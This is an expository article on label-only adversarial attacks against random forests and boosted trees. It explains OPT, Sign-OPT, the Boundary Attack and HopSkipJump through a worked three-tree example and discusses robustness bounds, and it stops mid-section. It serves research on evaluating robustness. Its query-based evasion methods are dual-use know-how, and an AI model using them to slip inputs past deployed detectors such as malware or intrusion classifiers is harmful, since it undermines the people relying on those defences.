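# Label-only adversarial attacks on tree ensembles and the upper bounds they give on robustness

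## Tree ensembles, adversarial perturbations and label queries

A label-only adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes a classifier give it a different class, using only the labels the classifier returns. Such attacks matter for random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, because the best-known attacks on neural networks follow the model's gradient and a sum of decision trees has no useful gradient. The distance between the original input and the new input found by a successful attack is an upper bound on the model's robustness at the original input. Determining whether a smaller change would also have worked is usually much harder.

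Both families are widely used on tabular data, which comes as rows of named features. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) reports that the boosted-tree library of that name was used in 17 of the 29 winning solutions that the competition site Kaggle published on its blog in 2015. One of the problems in those competitions was malware classification, where malware writers have a reason to look for inputs that the model gets wrong. *What Functions Does XGBoost Learn?* (Ki and Guntuboyina, 2026) still describes XGBoost as one of the most widely used machine learning algorithms, and *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) includes CatBoost, another boosted-tree library, as a strong baseline alongside large pretrained neural networks for tables.

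### How trees add up to a label

A decision tree sorts inputs by thresholds. Each internal node holds one feature and one threshold. An input whose value on that feature is at most the threshold goes to the left child, and any other input goes to the right. The path ends at a leaf, which holds a number. An ensemble of K trees passes the input down every tree and adds the K numbers:

F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

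With two classes, −1 and +1, the label is the sign of F(x). With more classes, a boosted model usually computes a separate sum for each class and returns the class with the largest sum.

A boosting algorithm adds trees one at a time, fitting each to reduce the remaining error of the current sum. A random forest grows its trees separately, with some randomness in each, and combines them at the end. According to *Ensemble methods*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, the library's forests average the trees' class probabilities, while the original random forest let each tree vote for a single class. Both rules compare a sum with a threshold. If tree t gives probability pₜ to class +1, the average exceeds one half exactly when the terms (pₜ − ½) add up to more than zero, and a vote is the special case in which every term is plus or minus one half. An attack can therefore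 treat forests and boosted models as one kind of object, a tree ensemble.

Take an ensemble of three trees on two features, x₁ and x₂, both between 0 and 1. (A round bracket leaves the endpoint out of an interval and a square bracket keeps it in.)

- Tree A gives −1.5 if x₁ ≤ 0.9 and +1.5 otherwise.
- Tree B gives +1 if x₁ lies in (0.60, 0.62] and 0 otherwise.
- Tree C gives +1 if x₂ lies in (0.55, 0.57] and 0 otherwise.

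The original input is x₀ = (0.5, 0.5). Tree A gives −1.5 there and the other two give 0, so F(x₀) = −1.5 and the label is −1.

### Boxes, and why the gradient is no help

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, a region with one interval for each feature. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, compute these boxes by walking down the tree. The root's box is the whole input space. At a node that splits feature j at threshold η, both children start with the parent's box. The left child lowers the upper limit on feature j to η, unless that limit was already lower, and the right child raises the lower limit to η, unless that limit was already higher. Tree B splits x₁ at 0.60 and 0.62, so its three leaves have the boxes x₁ ≤ 0.60, 0.60 < x₁ ≤ 0.62 and x₁ > 0.62.

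If we take one leaf from each tree, the intersection of their boxes is another box, or empty if two of them don't overlap. All inputs in a non-empty intersection reach the same list of leaves (their leaf tuple), so every term of the sum is constant there, and so is F. The three trees allow 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 choices of leaves, of which 12 give a non-empty box. F has the following values in those 12 boxes.

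| | x₁ ≤ 0.60 | 0.60 < x₁ ≤ 0.62 | 0.62 < x₁ ≤ 0.9 | x₁ > 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0.57 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.55 < x₂ ≤ 0.57 | −0.5 | **+0.5** | −0.5 | +2.5 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.55 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Four boxes carry the label +1. Three are stacked to form the strip beyond x₁ = 0.9, which covers a tenth of the square. The fourth is close to x₀ and is 0.02 wide and 0.02 high. In this box, Trees B and C each add 1, and together they outweigh Tree A's −1.5. Neither can flip the label alone, because −1.5 + 1 is still negative. The small box has 1/250 of the strip's area.

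Libraries differ on which side of a split includes the threshold. XGBoost separates x < t from x ≥ t, as Ki and Guntuboyina note, so its boxes contain their lower edges but not their upper ones. In the example, this affects only the labels of points exactly on a threshold.

F is constant inside a box, so every partial derivative is zero. On an edge between boxes with different sums, F jumps and the derivative does not exist. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, describe these models as non-continuous step functions and note that the flat regions can be large. An attack on a neural network typically computes the gradient of a loss by back-propagation and steps along it. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, observed that this fails on boosted trees even when the attacker has the entire model. Estimating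 a gradient from small test steps also fails. In the example, any step from x₀ that changes each feature by less than 0.05 leaves F at exactly −1.5.

### The minimal adversarial perturbation

A perturbation δ is a vector of changes, one for each feature, and it is adversarial if adding it to the input changes the label. The minimal adversarial perturbation r* is the size of the smallest one:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x₀ + δ) ≠ y₀

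Here f maps each input to its label, and y₀ = f(x₀) is the original label, usually assumed to be correct. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) also requires x₀ + δ to be a permissible input and rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1, so that a change of 0.1 means a tenth of any feature's range.

The norm ‖δ‖ turns the vector of changes δ into a single number. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) describes the kind of change that each common norm favours. The worked ensemble shows how the choice of norm affects the distances.

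| Norm | Size of δ | Changes it favours | From x₀ to the small box | From x₀ to the strip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | a few features, by limited amounts | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | small changes over more features | about 0.112 | 0.40 |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | an even spread with a small maximum | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The distance to a box depends on how far each feature must move. A feature whose value already lies in the box's interval needs no change, and any other feature has to move to the nearer edge. For the small box, x₁ must rise from 0.50 to 0.60 and x₂ from 0.50 to 0.55, so the changes are 0.10 and 0.05. The ℓ∞ distance is the larger change, 0.10, and the ℓ2 distance is √(0.10² + 0.05²) = √0.0125 ≈ 0.112. For the strip, x₁ must rise by 0.40 and x₂ can stay where it is, so the distance is 0.40 in every norm.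 The small box is nearer, so r* is 0.10 in ℓ∞ and about 0.112 in ℓ2. The corner (0.60, 0.55) lies just outside the half-open box, so r* is a limit that adversarial inputs approach. For example, (0.601, 0.551) flips the label at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.101, and (0.6001, 0.5501) does so at 0.1001.

A second argument also shows that no closer adversarial example exists in ℓ∞. If x₁ ≤ 0.60, Tree A gives −1.5, Tree B gives 0 and Tree C gives at most 1, so the sum is at most −0.5. Changing the label therefore requires raising x₁ by more than 0.10.

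The choice of norm can change which region is nearest. Kantchelian et al. also consider ℓ0, which counts the features that change. Under ℓ0, the strip is closer than the small box because reaching it takes a change to one feature rather than two. Perturbation sizes in different norms are also not comparable, and they can differ more as the number of features grows. Changing all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1.

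Checking twelve boxes is easy, but XGBoost users commonly allow several hundred to a few thousand trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding r* for general ensembles is NP-complete, which is why approximate attacks are useful.

The condition f(x₀ + δ) ≠ y₀ describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class t beforehand and needs f(x₀ + δ) = t. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) expresses both goals through a margin between class scores, and the attack succeeds when its margin is positive. The untargeted margin is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the original class. The targeted margin is the score of t minus the highest score among the rest. With two classes, the goals coincide. With more than two, a targeted success is still an untargeted success, so the size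 of its perturbation is a valid upper bound on r*, but the bound may be loose because another class may be nearer.

### What the attacker can observe

Attacks differ in how much of the model the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the trees themselves, with every threshold and leaf value. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks and includes knowledge of the training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence scores, and decision-based attacks, which use only the final label. Many papers call the second kind "hard-label", which means the same as "label-only". A label query is one request that returns only the predicted class.

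Suppose the attacker on the worked ensemble tries the point (0.61, 0.5), which raises F from −1.5 to −0.5. An attacker who receives scores can see this progress. An attacker who receives only labels gets −1, as at x₀ and (0.4, 0.5), and so cannot tell the useful step from the useless one. An attacker who holds the trees can work out without any queries that also raising x₂ to 0.56 will change the label.

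Many researchers still care most about label access because it assumes so little. *HopSkipJumpAttack* calls it the most practical threat model and gives reasons to keep the number of queries small. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, some services charge for each query, and a provider may treat a burst of near-identical inputs as fraud. An attack therefore usually runs under a query budget, a cap on the number of queries per input. Researchers designed several label-only attacks for neural networks, but the same code runs on a forest because it only needs to evaluate f. This is partly why people use these attacks to test tree ensembles even when they could read the thresholds directly.

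### Upper bounds, lower bounds and accuracy on a test set

Any adversarial perturbation is one of the candidates in the minimisation that defines r*, so it cannot be smaller than r*. It makes no difference how the attacker came across it. A verifier, an algorithm that computes r* exactly or proves that no label change exists within some radius, supplies the other side:

lower bound ≤ r* ≤ size of any adversarial perturbation found

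Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks and verifiers in their verification paper. An attack's upper bound is easy to check by running the adversarial input through the model and looking at the label, whereas a lower bound is only as reliable as the proof behind it.

Suppose a label-only attack starts at x₀, moves to the right and gets the label +1 at (0.95, 0.5). That query proves r* ≤ 0.45. Further queries along the same line can lower the bound only to just over 0.40, where the strip begins. Both bounds are correct, but in ℓ∞ even the tighter one is four times the true value. The point (0.601, 0.551) lowers the upper bound to 0.101. Since every label change needs x₁ above 0.60, r* is between 0.10 and 0.101. The lower bound came from reading the trees, and queries that failed to find a label change would not have proved it.

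Researchers more often report on a whole test set. Robust accuracy at size ε is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation up to ε. An input that passes this test also survives whatever perturbations a particular attack happens to try, but an input can survive the attack and still have an adversarial perturbation that the attack missed. Hence:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

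where certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a verifier has proved safe. The direction is easy to get backwards, because some papers count errors instead. Andriushchenko and Hein describe heuristic attacks as giving lower bounds on the robust test error and certificates as giving upper bounds, which is the same statement.

Their 2019 results show how much these quantities can differ. On the cod-rna dataset, ordinary boosted trees had a test accuracy of 96.6%. Under perturbations of up to 0.025 in ℓ∞, an exact solver found a robust accuracy of 62.4%, while a much faster certificate, which bounds each tree separately, could guarantee only 52.9%. For ordinary trees that separate handwritten 2s from 6s, at ε = 0.3, the exact robust accuracy was 10.4% and the certificate guaranteed nothing. When the two researchers took the certificate into account during training, the gap on the same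 digits almost closed, with an exact robust accuracy of 96.2% and a guarantee of 95.9%. The looseness of a bound thus depends heavily on the model, and a method that gives a tight bound for one ensemble may give a very loose one for another.

A recent study of network intrusion detectors got a very different result. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained a random forest and an XGBoost model to flag malicious traffic, attacked both, and then ran an exact solver on them. At the largest budget, 0.5 per feature on a standardised logarithmic scale, the forest still detected 99.3% of malicious flows under an attack that used the models' scores and split thresholds. The solver left some flows undecided but showed that the true figure was between 98.8% and 99.3%, so the attack had missed little or nothing on the forest. Zaro could not have known this without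 the solver, and writes of the attack-based scores that "a stronger attack could only lower it". For XGBoost, the detection rate was 99.2% under attack, slightly below the certified rate of at least 99.3%. The rate under attack cannot be lower than the certified rate for the same inputs and permitted changes, so the two percentages cannot rest on exactly the same flows and rules.

Zaro let the attacker alter only 42 of the 82 features, those that a sender of traffic can influence, while Andriushchenko and Hein let every feature change. Zaro suggests, but did not check, that many splits use the features the attacker could not alter. Robust accuracy is specific to a model, a norm, a size ε and a list of features that may change, and a figure does not carry over when any of these is different. These results therefore do not show that tree ensembles have become robust since 2019.

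## Searching for the direction in which the boundary is nearest

A label-only attacker cannot tell whether it is making progress until the label changes. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues addressed this with OPT, an attack that splits a perturbation into a direction and a distance. Label queries can measure how far the input must move in a given direction before its label changes, and an optimiser can try to reduce that distance by adjusting the direction in small steps. Sign-OPT, published a year later, needed far fewer queries for each adjustment. Both attacks rely on the distance changing smoothly with the direction. On a tree ensemble, a small change in direction can change the distance abruptly, and the queries along a direction can skip past the nearest label change.

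### The boundary distance

The boundary distance g(θ) is the distance from x₀ to the first label change along the direction θ:

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 such that f(x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖) ≠ y₀

Dividing by ‖θ‖ removes the length of θ, so only its direction matters. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes f(…) = t. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets g(θ) = +∞ for directions that never reach another label.

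Every perturbation is a move of some length in some direction, so the minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest boundary distance:

r* = min over θ of g(θ)

The new problem has the same answer as the old one, but each candidate now has a numerical value to compare with the others instead of only a label.

Distances in this section are in ℓ2. Cheng and colleagues found g harder to optimise in ℓ∞, where the size of a perturbation is its largest change to any feature. Their ℓ∞ version fixes a size ε and minimises a penalty, the sum over features of the squared amount by which each change exceeds ε. The penalty is zero once every change is within ε, so this version searches for any perturbation of size at most ε rather than the smallest one.

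### Measuring the distance with labels

For a new direction, OPT first queries the points at distances α, 2α, 3α and so on until the label changes, say at iα. A label change then lies between (i − 1)α and iα, and OPT locates it more precisely by bisection. If the midpoint still has the original label, it becomes the near end of the interval. Otherwise it becomes the far end. Each query halves the interval, so 13 queries shrink an interval of 0.05 to less than 0.00001.

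The procedure returns the far end of the final interval, where a query has produced a wrong label. This distance is therefore an upper bound on r*, even if the walk missed a closer misclassified point.

Later in the search, most directions differ only slightly from one that the attacker has already measured. OPT then skips the coarse walk and starts from the previous distance v. The attacker moves in steps of 1%, outwards if the point at distance v in the new direction still has the original label and inwards otherwise, until the label changes. Bisection then locates the boundary between the last two points. With v near 0.45 and a tolerance of 0.00001, the whole procedure takes about 11 queries if the boundary has moved by less than 1%.

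This shortcut assumes that the boundary nearest to v is the one that determines g. Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019) note in a footnote to *Sign-OPT* that bisection alone works only in a small local region, and that computing g in general requires a fine-grained search first.

### Turning the direction

With g measurable, OPT can use zeroth-order optimisation, which minimises a function using only its values. The attacker draws a random vector u from a Gaussian distribution, measures g at θ and at the slightly different direction θ + βu, and computes

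ĝ = [(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β] · u

The fraction estimates the slope of g along u. ĝ points along u if g rises in that direction and opposite to u if g falls, so the update θ ← θ − ηĝ, where η is the step size, moves θ in a direction in which g decreases. Cheng and colleagues set β to 0.005.

A single random vector gives a very noisy estimate when there are many features, so OPT averages the estimates from 20 vectors. In tests on a neural network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, most of the improvement came from the first five vectors. With one vector per step, the attack ended at an average perturbation of 2.05 after about 9,800 queries. With five, it reached 1.06 after 59,900 queries, and with 20, it reached 1.01 after 126,500.

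Two other choices affect the number of queries. OPT picks the step size η by a backtracking line search, which tries a step and shortens it if g has not fallen enough. This uses extra queries, but the attacker doesn't have to tune η by hand. OPT also measures g along 100 random directions and starts from the one with the smallest value.

### Why one query can replace a measurement

OPT remeasures the distance to the boundary for each of its 20 random vectors. Each measurement takes 11 queries, so a step uses 220 queries before the line search. Sign-OPT needs only the sign of each difference in distance, which shows whether turning towards the random vector u brings the boundary nearer or takes it further away, and it can find that sign with a single query.

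The attacker already knows g(θ), so they move exactly that far in the new direction and ask for the label:

sign(g(θ + εu) − g(θ)) = +1 if f(x₀ + g(θ)·(θ + εu)/‖θ + εu‖) = y₀, and −1 otherwise

Here ε is a small smoothing parameter, which plays the same role as β in OPT. If the label at that point is already wrong, the boundary in the new direction is no further away than before. If the label is still y₀, the attacker concludes that the boundary lies further out. Sign-OPT doesn't use the size of the difference, which would take a bisection to find. It draws Q random vectors, multiplies each by its sign, and averages them to get ĝ. Cheng, Singh and colleagues settled on Q = 200. Sign-OPT then measures g properly once per step, along the updated direction, and chooses the step size with OPT's line search.

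Discarding the sizes of the differences makes each vector less informative, but the attacker can afford many more vectors. Ma and colleagues worked out how well the signs recover the true gradient if the random vectors are at right angles to one another. With d features and q vectors, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient has the expected value

E[γ²] = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

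Exact slopes along the same q vectors would give q/d, because each of d perpendicular directions captures an equal share of the gradient on average. For large q, using only the signs therefore gives about 2/π, or 64%, of what exact slopes would.

| Features | Method | Queries for one estimate | Expected squared cosine | Typical cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 (a small colour image) | 20 measured slopes | about 220 | 0.0065 | 0.08 |
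| 3,072 | 200 signs | 200 | 0.042 | 0.20 |
| 30 (a modest table) | 30 signs | 30 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

For roughly the same number of queries, the sign estimate is more than twice as well aligned with the gradient of the image model, but it is still poor, about 78 degrees off. The gradient is much easier to estimate for a table with 30 features, because 30 perpendicular vectors span the whole space. All these figures hold only if g has a gradient.

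Cheng, Singh and colleagues report that Sign-OPT needed 5 to 10 times fewer queries than earlier attacks on neural networks. Against ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, Sign-OPT's average perturbation after 30,000 queries was 2.99, compared with 16.77 for OPT. They also tried a variant, SVM-OPT, which looks for a single vector consistent with all Q signs by solving the optimisation problem behind a support vector machine. It performed about the same as plain averaging.

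### What the convergence theorems assume

Cheng and colleagues prove that OPT gets close to a stationary point, a direction where the gradient of g is zero. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- The gradient of g is Lipschitz continuous with some constant L. If two directions differ by a small amount, their gradients differ by at most L times that amount.
- The smoothing parameter satisfies β ≤ δ/(dL), where δ is the gradient size that the attacker is willing to accept.
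- The measurement error in g is at most of order βδ², which bisection can achieve with relatively few extra queries.

OPT then needs at most on the order of d/δ² iterations for the expected squared gradient, averaged over the iterations, to fall to δ². Doubling the number of features doubles this bound, and halving δ quadruples it. The bound is on iterations, each of which takes many queries. It also concerns stationary points, which may be local minima far above r*.

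In the first version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues already state a bound of order d²/δ³ for a g that has kinks but is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its values cannot change faster than some fixed rate. The bound does not cover jumps in g.

Sign-OPT's own theorem also assumes a Lipschitz gradient, and it further requires a bounded gradient and symmetric, single-peaked noise. After T iterations, the expected size of the gradient is of order √d/√T + d/√Q. More iterations shrink only the first term. With 784 features and Q = 200, the second term is about 55 before any constants, so the theorem guarantees little at the settings the researchers used. In their experiments, Q affected how fast the attack converged but not its final result, which suggests that the bound is pessimistic for neural networks.

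Later attacks have mostly kept the objective and the smoothness assumption. Ma and colleagues add gradients from substitute models that the attacker owns. Against a Swin Transformer, another image classifier, their Prior-OPT attack with five substitutes reached an average perturbation of 2.6 after 10,000 queries, compared with 9.9 for Sign-OPT. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) add momentum, so each step also uses the accumulated effect of earlier ones. They prove that the expected gap to the optimum shrinks like 1/T², again under smoothness assumptions. Both groups tested their attacks on image classifiers.

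*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) traces this line of work to OPT and separates it from attacks that estimate the slope of the boundary itself. *GuidedRay* (2026) also distinguishes RayS, an ℓ∞ attack that does not use gradients. RayS restricts the direction to a pattern of plus and minus signs, flips blocks of signs, and keeps the flips that reduce the boundary distance. It does not need g to be smooth, but the attacker still has to measure that distance correctly.

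### Where g jumps on a tree ensemble

Cheng and colleagues describe g as usually continuous, because a small change in direction usually changes the distance only slightly. They extend this to boosted trees, with a two-dimensional example in which the classifier is discontinuous but the plotted g is continuous. Their example may well be right, but whether g is continuous for other ensembles depends on how the boxes are arranged around x₀, and g is discontinuous for the worked ensemble.

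Let φ be the angle between the direction and the x₁ axis, measured towards larger x₂. A ray reaches the strip beyond x₁ = 0.9 when x₁ has risen by 0.40, at distance 0.40/cos φ. It hits the small box only if, at some distance, x₁ has risen by 0.10 to 0.12 and x₂ by 0.05 to 0.07. The ratio of the rise in x₂ to the rise in x₁ is tan φ, so tan φ must be between 0.05/0.12 and 0.07/0.10, which puts φ between about 22.6 and 35.0 degrees.

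| Angle φ | First region with label +1 | g |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | strip | 0.400 |
| 22° | strip | 0.431 |
| just below 22.6° | strip | 0.433 |
| just above 22.6° | small box | 0.130 |
| 26.6° | small box, at its nearest corner | 0.112 |
| 28° | small box | 0.113 |
| just below 35.0° | small box | 0.122 |
| just above 35.0° | strip | 0.488 |
| 60° | none inside the unit square | ∞ |

At 22.6 degrees, g drops from 0.433 to 0.130. Just below that angle, the ray misses the lower right corner of the box and continues to the strip. g can jump like this wherever a ray just misses the corner of one box and the next label change is further away. Without the small box, g would be continuous near these angles, even though F would still be a step function.

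Neither version of OPT's theorem covers this ensemble. At the jump, L would have to be infinite, so no positive β satisfies β ≤ δ/(dL). The slope estimates there are also far too large. Across the jump, a difference of 0.303 divided by 0.005 gives a slope of about 61, while the slope of 0.40/cos φ at 28 degrees is 0.24. Ma and colleagues cap their gradient estimates because finite differences sometimes make them very large.

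The true minimum is at 26.6 degrees, where g has a kink. As the angle increases, the slope changes abruptly there from −0.22 to +0.06, so no nearby direction has a gradient close to zero. At 0 degrees, where the strip is nearest, g is smooth and its gradient is exactly zero. A search for a near-stationary point can therefore stop at the strip, but never at the corner that gives r*.

Sign-OPT's one-query test has a related weakness, because it checks only one point on the new ray. Suppose the current direction is at 22 degrees, with g = 0.431, and the attacker tests 24 degrees. At distance 0.431 in the new direction, x₁ is 0.894, just short of the strip, and the label is still −1. The attacker concludes that the boundary is farther away in this direction, but the ray enters the small box at distance 0.123 and leaves it well before 0.431. A wrong label at the tested point shows that the new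 direction is at least as good as the old one, but the original label there doesn't rule out a closer boundary unless the label changes only once along the ray.

### A search that starts at 28 degrees

Suppose the attacker starts in the direction at 28 degrees, where g is only about 1% above the true minimum. The ray enters the small box at distance 0.113, leaves it at 0.136, and reaches the strip at 0.453.

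A coarse walk in steps of 0.05 misses the small box, because the query at 0.10 falls short of it and the query at 0.15 is past it. Every query returns −1 until the distance reaches 0.50, where x₁ is 0.941 and the point is in the strip. Bisection between 0.45 and 0.50 then returns a distance of about 0.453, with an adversarial input near (0.900, 0.713).

Suppose instead that the attacker has the adversarial point at distance 0.50 and bisects between it and x₀. The midpoint at 0.25 has the label −1, so bisection discards everything closer, including the small box. The next midpoints, 0.375 and 0.4375, also have the label −1, and bisection again converges to 0.453. Starting from another point of the strip on this ray would not help, because all of these points are between 0.453 and 0.566 from x₀, and the first midpoint always lands between the small box and the strip.

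The result, 0.453, is a valid upper bound on r*, but it is not g(θ), which is 0.113. The attacker has measured the distance to the second region on the ray and cannot tell this from the labels received.

From here, the local remeasurement keeps the search on the strip. Turning by 0.005 radians (0.29 degrees) towards the x₁ axis moves the strip's boundary from 0.4530 to 0.4518. The estimated slope is 0.24 per radian, and the downhill direction is towards smaller angles. With a step size of 1, successive updates give:

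| Step | Angle | Distance found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0° | 0.453 |
| 1 | 14.5° | 0.413 |
| 2 | 8.4° | 0.404 |
| 3 | 5.0° | 0.402 |
| 4 | 3.0° | 0.401 |

The first update overshoots the best angle, 26.6 degrees, and leaves the range of angles in which a ray can hit the small box. Further steps approach a distance of 0.40, about 3.6 times the true r* of 0.112. Sign-OPT would move the same way, because its test at distance 0.453 also compares positions of the strip.

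Trying more starting directions does not fix this, because a walk in steps of 0.05 misses the small box in every direction. Every point of the box is between 0.112 and 0.139 from x₀, and the walk queries points at distances 0.10 and 0.15 but none in between. A random direction falls between 22.6 and 35.0 degrees about 3.4% of the time, so 100 independent starts have a 97% chance of including at least one such direction, but the walk along it would still miss the box.

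A finer walk fixes the problem in this case. With steps of 0.02, the query at 0.12 lands in the box and bisection returns 0.113. Local remeasurement then follows the box's boundary, and a line search that rejects steps that overshoot the kink can reduce the distance to about 0.112. The final distance therefore depends on whether one early query happens to land inside a box 0.02 wide.

*batch_attack.py*, a script in the code released with OPT, uses a finer walk of this kind. It starts at distance 1, moves outwards by 5% at a time until the label is wrong, and then checks 99 evenly spaced points between there and x₀ before bisecting. On the 28-degree ray, the starting point has x₁ = 1.38, which is outside the unit square, but the trees still label it +1. The 99 points are then about 0.01 apart, and two of them fall in the small box. The script would therefore find the right distance, using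 about 110 queries for one direction. Checking 100 starting directions this way would take about 11,000 queries.

### How much this matters on larger ensembles

Real ensembles can have much thinner boxes. One of the boosted models that Cheng and colleagues attacked had 255 trees with up to 500 leaves each, so it could have up to about 127,000 splits. A ray crosses each threshold at most once, so F could change up to that many times along the ray. The actual number is likely to be much smaller, because a split affects only the inputs that reach its node. Even so, 99 points can easily miss a thin region with a different label. OPT found small perturbations on that model, so the method is useful on trees, but smaller perturbations may exist.

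Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *BOSH*, ran Sign-OPT repeatedly on one MNIST image from different random starting directions. The final perturbations ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 on a boosted-tree model, compared with 1.36 to 1.55 on a neural network. They conclude that a single run on boosted trees cannot reflect the minimal perturbation, and they attribute the spread to local minima, many of which are visible in their plot of the tree model's boundary. Missed boxes would produce the same kind of spread, and the final distances alone cannot distinguish the two causes. Escaping a local minimum requires a new direction, whereas finding a missed box may require only a finer walk along the current one.

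## Moving along the boundary and getting out of local minima

OPT and Sign-OPT treat a perturbation as a direction and remeasure the distance to the boundary each time they change that direction. The Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump start from any misclassified input and move it towards x₀ while keeping it misclassified. On a tree ensemble, the boundary between labels consists of flat faces, and both attacks tend to stop at the point on their current face that is nearest to x₀. Some later attacks run many searches at once, and others try only a small set of directions. Distances are again in ℓ2 unless stated otherwise.

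### A random walk that stays misclassified

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack. The attacker draws random inputs until the model misclassifies one, and then repeats two moves:

1. Add a random vector whose length is a fraction δ of the current distance from x₀, and project the result onto the sphere around x₀, so that the distance stays the same.
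2. If the label is still wrong, move towards x₀ by a fraction ε of the distance and query again.

The attacker keeps a new point only if the model misclassifies it and it is no farther from the original input than the current point. The distance from the original input to each kept point is an upper bound on r*.

The attacker sets δ, the length of the sideways moves, based on how often they succeed. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of the moves should produce inputs that are still misclassified. The attacker shortens the moves when far fewer succeed and lengthens them otherwise. The attacker adjusts ε in a similar way, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero.

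This takes many queries. On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image on average, while a strong gradient-based attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many gradient computations. But the starting point mattered little in one test by Brendel and colleagues, where ten runs on the same image ended in two minima at similar distances. The Sign-OPT runs on a boosted-tree model in the previous section varied far more, ending at distances between 0.5 and 1.5.

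In the worked ensemble, the strip makes up 99.6% of the misclassified area, so the walk almost always starts there. Near (0.9, 0.7), a small move along the circle around x₀ stays in the strip if it goes towards the x₁ axis and leaves it if it goes the other way, so about half of the sideways moves succeed and the point moves down the face. At (0.9, 0.5), the circle only touches the strip, so every sideways move gives the label −1. Both step sizes shrink, and the attack stops at distance 0.40. To reach the small box from there, a single step would have to cut the distance by about 65%, to 0.139 or less.

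### Estimating the normal from labels

In the Boundary Attack, a rejected move costs a query and leaves the point where it was. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use the labels of such points too, since each label shows on which side of the boundary a point lies. One iteration works as follows:

1. Bisect the line between the current misclassified point and x₀ until the point, x, is just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
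2. Query random points close to x, and use their labels to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it.
3. Step from x along the estimated normal, deeper into the misclassified region. In iteration t, the first step to try has length ‖x − x₀‖/√t, and the attacker halves it until the label is wrong.
4. Bisect again, from the new point towards x₀.

The third part moves the point further from x₀, but the line back to x₀ crosses the boundary at a new place, usually closer to x₀ than x was.

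Let φ(z) be +1 if the model misclassifies z and −1 otherwise. With B random vectors u₁, …, u_B of length 1 and a small radius δ, the estimate is

n̂ = (1/(B − 1)) · Σ (φ(x + δu_b) − φ̄) u_b

where φ̄ is the average of the B signs. Vectors that lead to a wrong label count positively and the others negatively, so the sum points into the misclassified region. Subtracting φ̄ reduces the noise when the labels are unbalanced, which happens because bisection never lands exactly on the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts the attack to classifiers with random outputs, describes n̂ as an estimate of the normal vector.

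Chen and colleagues start with B = 100 and increase it in proportion to √t. At iteration 40, an estimate takes 632 queries, and all 40 estimates together have used about 17,000. For d features, they set δ to the distance from x₀ divided by d, and stop bisecting once the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2) times the length of the line. These rules suit images better than tables with few features. With ten features, bisection stops at about 3% of the line's length, so the final point may overshoot the boundary by that much. With two features, it stops after two halvings. The calculations below use a finer bisection and a smaller δ.

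The convergence theorem for HopSkipJump shows that the search approaches a stationary point, where the line from x₀ meets the boundary at a right angle. It assumes that the attacker knows the true gradient of the margin between class scores, and that the steps shrink slightly faster than the 1/√t of the actual attack. Most importantly for trees, it also requires the margin to be smooth and the size of its gradient to stay above some positive value on the boundary. A tree ensemble meets neither of these conditions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that "gradient direction" needs another definition for a random forest.

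### What happens on a flat face

Each split compares one feature with one threshold, so the normal to each face of the boundary points along one feature's axis. This makes the normal easy to estimate. If δ is small enough that all the sampled points lie near a single face, their labels depend only on that feature, and the errors in the other features cancel on average.

An attacker who knows that the model is a tree ensemble could find the normal with far fewer queries. Bisection ends with two nearby points that have different labels, usually separated by a single threshold. The attacker copies half of the features from one point to the other, queries the mixture, and can tell from the label which half contains the threshold. Repeating this finds the right feature among 83 in seven queries, whereas HopSkipJump uses 100 for its first estimate.

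The trouble on trees is where an accurate normal leads. Suppose HopSkipJump starts at (0.95, 0.80), in the strip of the worked ensemble. Bisection moves the point to (0.900, 0.767), on the face at x₁ = 0.9. With 100 random vectors, the estimate is typically within about 6 degrees of the true normal, which points along the x₁ axis. The step to the right would leave the unit square, so the attack clips the point to (1.000, 0.767). The line from there to x₀ crosses the face at (0.900, 0.713). Ignoring the noise, the search continues like this:

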